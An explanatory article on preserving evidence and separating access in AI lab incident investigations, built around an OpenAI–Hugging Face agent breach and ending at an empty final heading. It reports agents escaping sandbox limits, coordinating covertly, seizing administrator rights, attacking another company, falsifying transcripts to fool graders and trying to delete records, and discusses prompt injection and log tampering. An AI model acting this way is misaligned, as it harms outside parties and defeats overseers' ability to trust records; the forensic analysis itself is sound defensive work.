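# Preserving evidence and separating access in AI safety incident investigations

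## What counts as evidence in an AI lab and who can change it

An AI safety incident investigation examines what an AI system did, or what people did with it, and who is responsible. Investigators work from records: the text a model read and wrote, the logs of the machines it ran on, the code and data behind it, and the messages of the staff in charge. When the incident happens inside an AI lab (a company that trains its own large models), nearly all of these records are on the lab's computers, and the people and programs under suspicion may be able to change them. Two practices address this problem. Preserving evidence means making copies early and keeping them where nobody can alter them unnoticed. Separating access means keeping control of those copies away from anyone whose conduct investigators may have to judge.

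### Incidents, faults and misconduct

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Much of what a lab needs to investigate internally is a hazard. For example, a model that tampers with its own test results may not have hurt anyone yet.

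In computer security, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an incident as anything that jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes security reporting as usually assuming a malicious attacker, with the system's operator as the victim. Safety reporting protects outsiders from the AI system itself. OpenAI concluded that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit either the security or the safety category after its July 2026 incident, in which models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

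An ordinary fault, such as a power failure or a bad software update, also does damage, but investigators looking for its cause don't have to worry that it deliberately edited the log. When they suspect misconduct, they do have to worry about tampering, because the suspect may have a reason to edit the log.

There is no settled definition of misconduct by an AI system. A workable one is that an AI agent appears to have acted outside its instructions or permissions, or to have concealed what it did. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The misconduct has to be described as "suspected". Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, want every investigation to keep open the possibility that a model working as built produced a harmful result without an attack. Misconduct by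 an insider is more familiar. An employee or contractor uses legitimate access to break the law or the lab's rules, or to hide that somebody else did.

At the start of an investigation, an agent's conduct is hard to separate from that of the people who instructed it, because agents act for people. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, suggest sorting each of an agent's actions into one of four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent itself, or indeterminate. Until that sorting is done, the agent and the people who instructed it are all implicated parties, meaning persons, teams or systems whose conduct the investigation may have to judge.

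### Hashes, snapshots and administrator rights

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single comma in a thousand-page log produces a completely different result. An investigator who computes the hash of a log on Monday and gets the same characters on Friday knows that the file is unchanged. The match doesn't show that the log was accurate on Monday. It also proves nothing if someone who can edit the log can also edit the record of Monday's hash.

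A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at a known moment. Investigators need snapshots because much of an AI system keeps changing as agents add to their memory, engineers update the configuration, and documents are added to or removed from the stores that models search. The usual practice is to hash a snapshot as soon as it is taken.

Administrator rights allow someone to read, change or delete almost anything on a system, including other people's files, and usually to decide who else may do so. An administrator can often switch off logging or shorten how long the system keeps its logs. These rights attach to a credential, such as a password or a digital key, and any person or program that presents the credential gets the rights. A log entry therefore shows which account acted, but doesn't establish who or what was using it.

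### The main records and who can alter them

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogue the traces that an AI system leaves at each stage, from planning documents to daily use, and advise investigators to search every stage wherever the suspected offence took place. The table covers the traces that matter most in a lab. Its last column describes how companies commonly run such systems, though a particular lab's permissions may differ.

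| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | How long it typically lasts | Who can normally alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: the record of one agent's run, with inputs, outputs and tool calls | What did the agent read, write and do? | Weeks to years, by retention rule | Platform engineers, storage administrators, and the agent if it can reach the files |
| Chain of thought: the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers | Why did the agent choose this action? | As long as the transcript, where the lab keeps it at all | The same parties |
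| Agent memory: notes carried from one run to the next | What did the agent know at the time? | Until the next overwrite | The agent, its user, administrators |
| Sandbox disk: storage of the isolated machine in which an agent runs | Which files did the agent create, run or delete? | Often only until the run ends | The agent, platform engineers |
| Infrastructure and identity logs | Which machine did what, and under which account? | A day to many months, by setting | Logging and identity administrators |
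| Code history | Who changed training, testing or monitoring code, and when? | Usually years | Repository administrators |
| Training data | Did someone plant or remove material the model learned from? | Long, though versions change | Data engineers, storage administrators |
| Model checkpoints: saved copies of a model at stages of its training | Which version acted, and when did the behaviour first appear? | Long for released models; interim copies may go sooner | Training engineers, storage administrators |
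| Staff messages | Who knew, who approved, who gave the order? | By company policy | Their authors where editing is allowed, messaging administrators, whoever sets the policy |

Default settings determine many of these lifetimes, regardless of how much a record might matter later. Gruber and Hilgert ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours and may remove entries from its list of helper agents an hour after they are created, but a transcript that the user "deletes" stays on the disk under a new name. One assistant on a user's own machine provides limited evidence about a lab's systems, but lab software has defaults too. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and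 for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies.

Some evidence is never saved to disk. OpenClaw does not store the full text that was in the model's context when the model acted, and most systems lose that text when the request ends unless someone has set up logging. Such evidence is called volatile because it changes or disappears unless someone captures it soon, and forensic investigators generally collect it first.

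A lab can read its own models' chain of thought in full, whereas outside customers often receive only a summary. Even the full text needs careful handling. Ezell and colleagues point to research in which the stated reasoning did not match what drove the model's output, and to an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. The chain of thought is therefore closer to the model's own account of its actions than to a record of them. Plainer parts of a transcript can also be wrong. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in the July 2026 incident had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts.

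Investigators can detect a false record by comparing it with a second record that someone else controls. Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. This comparison works only if the party who altered the transcript had no access to the log. Staeves and colleagues note that hosting companies and other outside providers typically keep usage and billing records, which may survive when the first party's copies do not.

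Training data and checkpoints pose a different problem. Staeves and colleagues judge that established methods are good enough to work out what an AI system did, but that investigators still lack methods to show how altered training settings shaped a model. They add that a model's behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone introduced a property deliberately. So if investigators suspect an engineer of sabotaging a model, the code history and staff messages will probably be better evidence of intent than the model itself.

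Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by the evidence they can access. The owner of a model can examine its internals and training data; a business that uses the model has its own logs and prompts; a regulator may start with only the model's outputs. In their worked example of a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product, the three parties reach conclusions of high, medium and low confidence about the same event. When an incident happens inside a lab, the party best able to explain it is also implicated, and the access that lets its staff read the evidence often lets them change it. An investigation therefore needs an evidence custodian, a person or body that controls the preserved copies and is not implicated.

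### What an agent's record should contain

Ezell and colleagues set out what an agent's activity log should hold if investigators are to find the cause of an incident. Their principle is a complete record of inputs and outputs for every component of the agent, because the fault may lie in any of them:

- for each AI model, the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning and planned actions, and the final actions and outputs. This includes any second model that checks the first;
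- for the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its user and tools, the original instructions, the commands it passed on, the results it received and the verdicts of any safety filters;
- for each tool, what the agent did or tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, the tool's state before and after, and how the agent got access, including whose credentials it used;
- for every entry, the time, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and the model or component involved.

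Besides the log, they want developers to keep a history of changes to each model version and the settings needed to re-run the event, such as the random seed. An agent may still act differently in a re-run, even with the same input, so the original record remains the main evidence.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a malicious email could make the office assistant disclose confidential data. From public information, they could say only that Copilot may have failed to recognise the hostile instruction, or may have recognised it and complied. These failures need different remedies, and telling them apart requires the intermediate prompts and the reasoning.

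Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, would add every read and write to the agent's memory, the messages between agents, and the chain of delegation, meaning who or what gave the agent its task and under which identity it made each tool call. They also want records of both the autonomy the agent was designed to have and the autonomy it had in practice. They observe that the EU's AI Act, which requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, does not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that a compromise built up in small steps may be discovered only after the six months have passed.

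Complete logs take up storage and expose private data. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that incident reports may be redacted, but that the developer keeps the full logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation follows. They favour longer periods where agents handle money or other risky tasks. The complete copy stays with the developer, who produces it on request. This is sensible for most incidents, but it gives an investigator little protection when the developer's own staff or systems are under suspicion.

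### Three situations that defeat ordinary incident response

The NIST guidance by Nelson and colleagues fairly represents ordinary practice. It recommends sending logs constantly to a small number of log servers, passing alerts to authorised staff and tools, and making the findings accessible to responders at all times. An incident lead often looks after the records of the response, and senior leadership gets regular updates on major incidents. The guidance also asks organisations to protect the integrity of evidence, limit access to authorised personnel and watch security tools for tampering. It accepts that many incidents will not need a formal chain of custody, which is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. These practices are reasonable when the adversary is outside the organisation, but they become a problem when the suspect is one of the authorised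 parties, as three cases illustrate.

Suppose a lab suspects that a coding agent with credentials for its computing cluster has altered test results. If those credentials open the ticketing system, the agent may also see the automatic alert that calls in the responders. If they give it access to the log servers, it can edit the record of its own actions. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate logs to conceal malicious activity. The standard remedy of rebuilding the affected machine from a clean backup can wipe the sandbox disk and the agent's memory before anyone has copied them. The tool that summarises the logs for the responders may also run on the same model as the suspected agent.

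When the suspect is **an engineer who runs the storage**, responders would be asking the suspect to preserve the evidence. Restricting access to authorised personnel does not stop the engineer, who is authorised. Collecting logs on a few servers makes them easier to analyse, but it also gives a few administrators access to the whole record. The engineer can delete snapshots as well as take them, and can replace a hash kept on the same system. Asking the engineer for copies also warns them of the investigation.

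A senior executive suspected of burying a safety finding may have no system permissions, and every file may match its recorded hash, but the executive can still influence the investigation through other people. The incident lead may report to the executive, who learns what investigators know from regular briefings. Under the NIST guidance, a report to law enforcement depends partly on management approval. An executive may also set the policy under which staff messages expire, narrow the question under investigation or declare the matter closed. Under the guidance, responders should notify human resources of malicious insider activity, but human resources usually answers to the same leadership.

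The cases can overlap because an agent normally works with credentials that a person issued. An entry under an engineer's account may therefore record the actions of the engineer, an agent following the engineer's instructions, or an agent that took the credentials without permission. A preservation plan that guards against only one of these could give another access to the evidence.

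## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the state of its records

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw to exploit. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each meant to work alone and without the internet. Agents got round both restrictions, and about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, running commands on dozens of the company's servers and copying private code and data. METR, an independent research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

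Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from the messages on that board and the transcripts of the agents' runs. The board was inside Artifactory, a system that OpenAI hosted to supply agents with approved software packages. Agents later gained administrator rights over Artifactory, so they may have been able to change the record of their own messages.

### From the first alert to the rebuilt server

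Agents posted their first message in Artifactory on 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board there and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Agents are first known to have gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June.

The next day a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. According to OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI does not report that anyone copied the board at that point. Letting the run continue produced more transcripts but gave the agents eight more days with administrator rights over the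 system that held their messages.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. On 5 July responders found a user account and configuration changes that nobody had authorised, which showed that Artifactory had been under hostile control at administrator level. They took it offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. At 01:16 UTC on 6 July they brought a fresh instance online, without the old messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the clearing of the board a side effect of the rebuild.

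OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or realise why the agents' messages mattered. Yet its own responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI has not explained why this knowledge did not reach the leaders, and it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, is harsher, saying that a team saw the board more than once and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone senior. OpenAI reports one such decision, made on 27 June, when the on-call staff chose to let the run continue. It does not say whether the team that saw the board in May decided anything.

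Part of the reason may be how staff classified the problem. In its page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue and only later as a product of misaligned behaviour. If responders saw the July outage the same way, their priorities would have been to close the hole and restore the service, and the old messages would have seemed like clutter. Those messages were the best available evidence of what the agents had told one another and since when.

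OpenAI approved the restart of its experiments on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had begun leaving messages in the new instance, and that night one of them started what became the main board. The board that METR later studied therefore starts almost two months after the first known message.

### Detection and containment

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents had regained administrator rights over Artifactory on the morning of 13 July, and by 19 July they had moved much further into the company's research infrastructure.

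OpenAI's security tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Two entries in OpenAI's chronology between those times matter for the evidence. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but an investigator would have to check before relying on the sensors' records. At 17:11, computing workloads and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted. The entry does not make clear whether agents deleted them, perhaps to cover their tracks, or staff did, perhaps as routine cleanup.

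Containment also changed much of the affected environment. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. They also reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Speed was a reasonable priority because agents still held administrator rights, but OpenAI does not state whether it took snapshots of the machines first.

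OpenAI did preserve one set of files before removing it. Agents had been storing these files in an outside account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. The companies had collected their records independently, so the match was much stronger evidence of who was responsible than either set alone. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

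The opposite mistake, leaving old material where agents can reach it, also caused a problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found items that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Preserving such material safely means copying it elsewhere and blocking access to the original.

By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family and had locked away the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the family that the earlier sweep had missed. It also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began to replace the encryption keys.

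This preserved the model as evidence and kept it out of use. It also prevented METR from running the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either. METR could read what the model had written in July but could not recreate the situation to see whether the model would repeat the behaviour.

On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach, including notes that its agent had left for itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). This was four weeks after the July rebuild and two weeks after the main containment work, so the demand could protect only the records that still existed.

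### OpenAI's revised response plan

OpenAI has since added a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The company is defining which behaviours staff must escalate and how severe each one is. These behaviours include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The plan will specify which teams must take part and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

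Monitors that read the models' chain of thought are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Under these rules, the staff on call on 27 June would probably have had to pause the run, because the alert was genuine. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

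Earlier detection helps preserve evidence because agents have less time to change it. But the published plan has no step for copying records before a rebuild, and it assigns no evidence custodian. In early July responders preserved the storage. The problem was that the people running the response did not know what was in it, and a faster alert would not necessarily have fixed that.

### What METR and Redwood received

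The outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, on questions and dates they had agreed with the company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal window as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material it reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data and OpenAI supplied it, in growing amounts over three visits:

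| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% |

The early transcripts came from a search for signs of specific steps in the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that did what the searcher already suspects and tends to miss the rest. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, close to one METR had proposed, and took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the earlier set. METR learned only during this visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, so an investigation that ended in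 early August would have missed the falsification.

The 1.2 million board entries came from a copy of about 20 million files and folders. METR focused on these entries because they carried the prefix agents used for their messages. It also examined the remaining 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher's help and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. METR identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them; the others were incomplete or damaged.

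### Gaps in the surviving records

METR tested coverage by tracing a random sample of board messages back to the transcripts. It estimates that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July, but that the transcripts contain only slightly over 90% of that activity, because some agents' transcripts are incomplete.

Some parts of the transcripts are missing because an agent's sandbox restarted from an earlier state, which removed the most recent stretch. Other transcripts stop too early. In two cases, the board holds messages that an agent apparently wrote after its transcript ends, half an hour later in one and two hours later in the other. One agent found its own messages on the board and noted that it did not remember sending them. A restart had removed them from its transcript, but they remained on the board, which served as an unintended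 backup.

The board copy is also incomplete because agents exchanged messages in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied section held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. METR found this estimate consistent with its own understanding but did not check it carefully. METR judged from the transcripts that only a small minority of the relevant messages went through channels outside Artifactory.

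The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When METR tested its method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The worst prediction was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few clock readings. The estimates are accurate enough to establish the order of events over a day, but sometimes not accurate enough to show which of two agents acted first.

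METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, that of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access, and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI told the investigators that the fresh instance had erased the old messages, and it has also stated that it preserved the old storage on 5 July. These statements can both be true, since OpenAI could hold a copy of the erased messages that it has not shown to outside investigators. OpenAI must have some records of the period, because its chronology dates the first board message to the minute. It has not published what the preserved storage contains or whether the old board can be recovered from it. OpenAI assured METR that no critical steps were missing from the interval, but METR had no data to test this.

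### Falsified and possibly deleted entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. Those that gave a reason wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators, though an altered record misleads investigators too.

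METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsification, because a very successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript. It thought this unlikely because the tests it saw were crude, and if agents had progressed from those to tampering that leaves no trace, it should also have found some cases of intermediate skill. This argument assumes that agents improve gradually and that the search could recognise the intermediate cases. METR used AI models for most of the search and knew of several falsified transcripts that the models had overlooked, so it expects the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

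OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both can be right if the graders and monitors read a different log, though neither organisation describes one. If such a log exists, comparing it with the 96 transcripts would show what the agents had changed.

Deletion is harder to rule out than falsification. OpenAI took the copy of the board on 20 July. If an agent deleted a message on 15 July, that copy would not contain it, and a matching hash would show only that nobody had changed the copy since 20 July.

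The agents had the means to edit or delete messages, since they regained administrator rights over Artifactory on 13 July, a week before the copy, and by 19 July also controlled the cluster it ran on. METR searched its transcripts for attempts to do so and found several, all unsuccessful. But those transcripts covered the period up to 13 July, when agents mostly lacked the rights to succeed. METR had no transcripts from the agents that took over OpenAI's infrastructure in the following days. It considers significant deletion unlikely, partly because agents had little reason to remove messages that were useful to them, but says it cannot rule it out.

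Comparing the transcripts with the board might reveal deletions, since a message that an agent posted but that is missing from the board may have been deleted. METR compiled a list of messages from the transcripts for a different purpose and counted about 110,000, compared with just over 70,000 messages and files on the board. It attributes the excess mainly to failed attempts to post and partly to duplicates. That is plausible, but the comparison could not reveal a few hundred deletions within a gap of about 40,000.

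The storage that OpenAI preserved on 5 July has the same limitation. Agents had held administrator rights over the old instance since 26 June, so even a perfect copy would show only what the agents had left there.

### What the records could and could not establish

The evidence for the week of the attack is strong because the board and the transcripts agree, and Hugging Face's own timeline supports them on the main events. These records establish that about 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. They also show that the agents started from ordinary ExploitGym tasks, with instructions to use only the intended flaw. Under the classes that Gruber and Hilgert suggest, agents initiated the attack themselves, although many individual agents were following requests from other agents. Many agents wrote in their chain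 of thought that Hugging Face was out of scope. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The records have gaps even within that week. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process ended the runs but does not know what it was, though OpenAI's infrastructure logs may well contain the answer. METR also could not tell whether agents used the administrator rights they gained on 13 July or, if so, what they did with them.

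The public has only OpenAI's account of the weeks before and the days after, though the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. Some of the findings are negative. For example, OpenAI found no evidence that other workloads had run software the agents had tampered with. How reliable these negative findings are depends on where the logs were kept, because agents had administrator rights over some of the systems involved.

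The records shown to outsiders also contain almost nothing about the staff. Internal messages, tickets and meeting notes would be needed to establish who saw the board in May, who was told about it after 27 June, and what the people who approved the restart on 7 July knew. OpenAI has not published those records, and its handling of the incident was outside METR's remit.

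## Forensic standards and the order in which evidence is captured

Hashing would not have exposed the transcripts that agents falsified in July. If OpenAI had hashed each transcript the moment its run ended, every hash would still match today, because the agents had already altered the content. Forensic methods can establish what happened to a record after capture, but they reveal much less about what happened earlier.

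### Integrity, authenticity, completeness and truth

**Integrity** means that the data have not changed since capture. The falsified transcripts would pass this test. Vela and Pellicer (2026) note in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that mismatched hashes reveal a change but do not necessarily show who made it.

**Authenticity** means that the record comes from its stated source. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a best-practice document for system administrators, requires a positive link between the material and the incident. A falsified transcript still passes this test because it did come from that agent's run. A logging server could add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, but it would sign the false entries along with the true ones.

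**Completeness** means that nothing relevant is missing. The July transcripts that lost a section when a sandbox restarted are incomplete. Hashing them would not reveal the gap, because a shortened file still has a valid hash.

**Truth** means that the content matches what happened, and the falsified transcripts fail this test. Establishing truth takes an independent record, a witness or a physical trace, because no check on the file alone is enough. A false record could still meet all five of Brezinski and Killalea's requirements, which are that evidence should be admissible, authentic, complete, reliable and believable. By "reliable" they mean that nothing in the evidence's collection or handling casts doubt on it.

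The same gap can affect the tools that investigators use. Vela and Pellicer built a program that classifies network traffic for forensic cases. They freeze the model after certifying it and check its hash to confirm that investigators are using the certified version. During development, a capture of real traffic revealed that the certification process had always trained a model that could only separate attacks from normal traffic, although it was meant to recognise several kinds of attack. The model labelled all the legitimate traffic in the capture as malicious. A hash check would not have revealed this fault, because the faulty model was the certified one. After the correction, the model classified about 87% of the legitimate traffic as normal.

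### What the forensic standards require

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), known as ISO/IEC 27037, is the international standard for the early stages of an investigation. Identification means searching for, recognising and documenting possible evidence. Collection means gathering physical items such as laptops, and acquisition means copying a defined set of data. Preservation means protecting the integrity or original condition of this evidence. The standard does not cover analysis, and it leaves admissibility to national law.

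Acquisition matters more than collection in an AI lab because investigators cannot physically remove a data centre. Identification matters at least as much as acquisition. In the standard's terms, OpenAI acquired the evidence but did not identify it when it preserved Artifactory's storage on 5 July.

The ISO/IEC standard defines spoliation as making or allowing a change that reduces the value of potential evidence, and tampering as doing so deliberately. An engineer who lets a relevant log expire has therefore spoiled evidence, even if nobody intended to hide anything. The standard also defines a process as repeatable if it gives the same result in the same test environment, and reproducible if it gives the same result in a different one, for example with another computer and operator.

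*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (NIST SP 800-86; Kent et al., 2006) divides data acquisition into three steps: making a plan, acquiring the data, and verifying the copy by comparing its hash with the original's. The plan ranks sources by their likely value, their volatility and the effort needed to acquire them. Analysts examine only copies and log every action and tool so that others can repeat the work.

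Kent and colleagues say the analyst or management should decide before collection starts whether the evidence may be needed for legal or disciplinary proceedings. If so, they require a chain of custody, and if the answer is unclear, they advise preserving the evidence by default. Any suspicion of misconduct should be enough to require a full chain of custody. The guide also uses the term "evidence custodian", but in a narrower sense, for one person at the scene who labels every item and records every action. It does not say that this person must be independent of the suspect, which is essential when the suspect is a person who works in the same building or an AI system that runs on the same servers.

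Brezinski and Killalea give the most practical advice:

- Collect first and analyse later.
- Bring trusted tools on read-only media, because an intruder may have altered the programs on the machine.
- Do not shut the machine down before collection is complete. Shutting down loses the contents of memory and may set off a script that wipes evidence.
- Make one exact copy as evidence and a second one for analysis, since analysis will almost certainly change the times at which files were last opened.
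- Record how far the machine's clock differs from UTC.
- Note who was present, what they did and how they reacted.
- When in doubt, collect too much, but stay out of personal files unless there are sufficient signs of a real incident.

These documents date from 2002 to 2012, before AI agents existed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the principles sound but find that the documents lack detail on the kinds of evidence an AI system produces, such as model weights, prompts, retrieved documents and tool-call traces.

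### A custody record from capture to handover

A chain of custody has to show who found an item, who held it and when, how each holder stored it, and how it passed from one person to the next. The invented record below follows the disk of a sandbox in which a coding agent may have altered test results. A running machine's disk changes constantly, so the responder takes a snapshot first and hashes the snapshot. The hashes in the record are shortened.

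| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:05 | Responder and witness | Take a snapshot from outside the sandbox, copy it to an encrypted drive, and note that the sandbox clock is 41 seconds fast | Snapshot and copy both give 7c1e…a904; the witness sends this value to the outside investigator |
| 3 March, 14:50 | Responder to evidence custodian | Hand over the drive; both sign | Custodian recomputes the hash: match |
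| 3 March, 15:30 | Custodian | Loads the copy into storage with a retention lock, which blocks deletion until a set date | Custodian reads the file back: match |
| 4 March, 09:10 | Custodian to analyst | Issues a working copy | Analyst recomputes the hash: match |
| 4 March, 17:30 | Analyst to custodian | Returns the working copy with notes on every tool used | Working copy gives e05b…11d7: no match; custodian checks the stored copy: match |
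| 12 March, 10:00 | Custodian to outside investigator | Transfers a fresh copy with the full custody record | Investigator recomputes the hash and compares it with the value received on 3 March: match |

The mismatch on 4 March is harmless if the record explains that the analyst's software updated the access times in the working copy and did not affect the stored copy. An analyst who doubts the findings can repeat the work on a fresh copy. Without the second check, a critic could argue that somebody had tampered with the evidence.

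The message to the outside investigator on 3 March does the most to protect the record, because an administrator could replace a hash that only the lab holds. Vela and Pellicer describe this weakness in their ranking of custody systems. The simplest systems only log access. Linked hashes make alterations detectable, but the register of hashes is still one system that an administrator might change. Digital signatures can show who was responsible for an action, and a distributed ledger removes the need to trust one custodian. Reviews of ledger-based proposals found that many had not got beyond laboratory prototypes. For a single investigation, sending the hash to an outsider on the first day gives some of the same protection and takes only an email.

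The record begins at 14:05. If the agent edited its files at 13:50, the edited files are what everyone has preserved so carefully.

### The order of volatility for AI systems

Brezinski and Killalea recommend capturing evidence from an ordinary computer by starting with the processor's short-term storage, then moving to memory and the list of running programs, temporary files, the disk, logs held elsewhere and, finally, archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a different order for AI systems, based on the stages of running and training a model.

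| Order | Evidence | Prospects of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on its specialised chips | Mostly out of reach unless engineers installed recording tools beforehand |
| 2 | Assembled context: the full text given to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents | Good if the serving software logs it; otherwise usually lost when the request ends |
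| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if capture was already running |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer and the agent software | Possible in principle, but tools for interpreting it are immature |
| 5 | Serving logs: requests, responses and routing decisions | Usually good if logging was on |
| 6 | Document stores that the model searches | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7 | Saved agent traces and agent memory | Good if the agent software records them |
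| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the model was made | Most stable, but usually only the developer has them |

The first three kinds of evidence on this list depend almost entirely on decisions made before an incident, so responders cannot simply work down the list. For those three, the order is mainly a guide to what a lab should record all the time. The list also has no separate entry for the sandbox disk, which should probably come just after host memory and before the logs.

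A larger problem is that the order ranks evidence only by how quickly it disappears by itself. A suspect with write access can alter or delete evidence that would otherwise last. Saved agent traces come seventh, but if the agent under suspicion can still alter them, they need protection before a server log that it cannot alter. The same applies to a checkpoint when the suspect is the engineer who manages model storage. Investigators can account for this using Kent and colleagues' three factors of value, volatility and effort, provided that volatility includes deliberate change.

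### Access and the evidence that explains the cause

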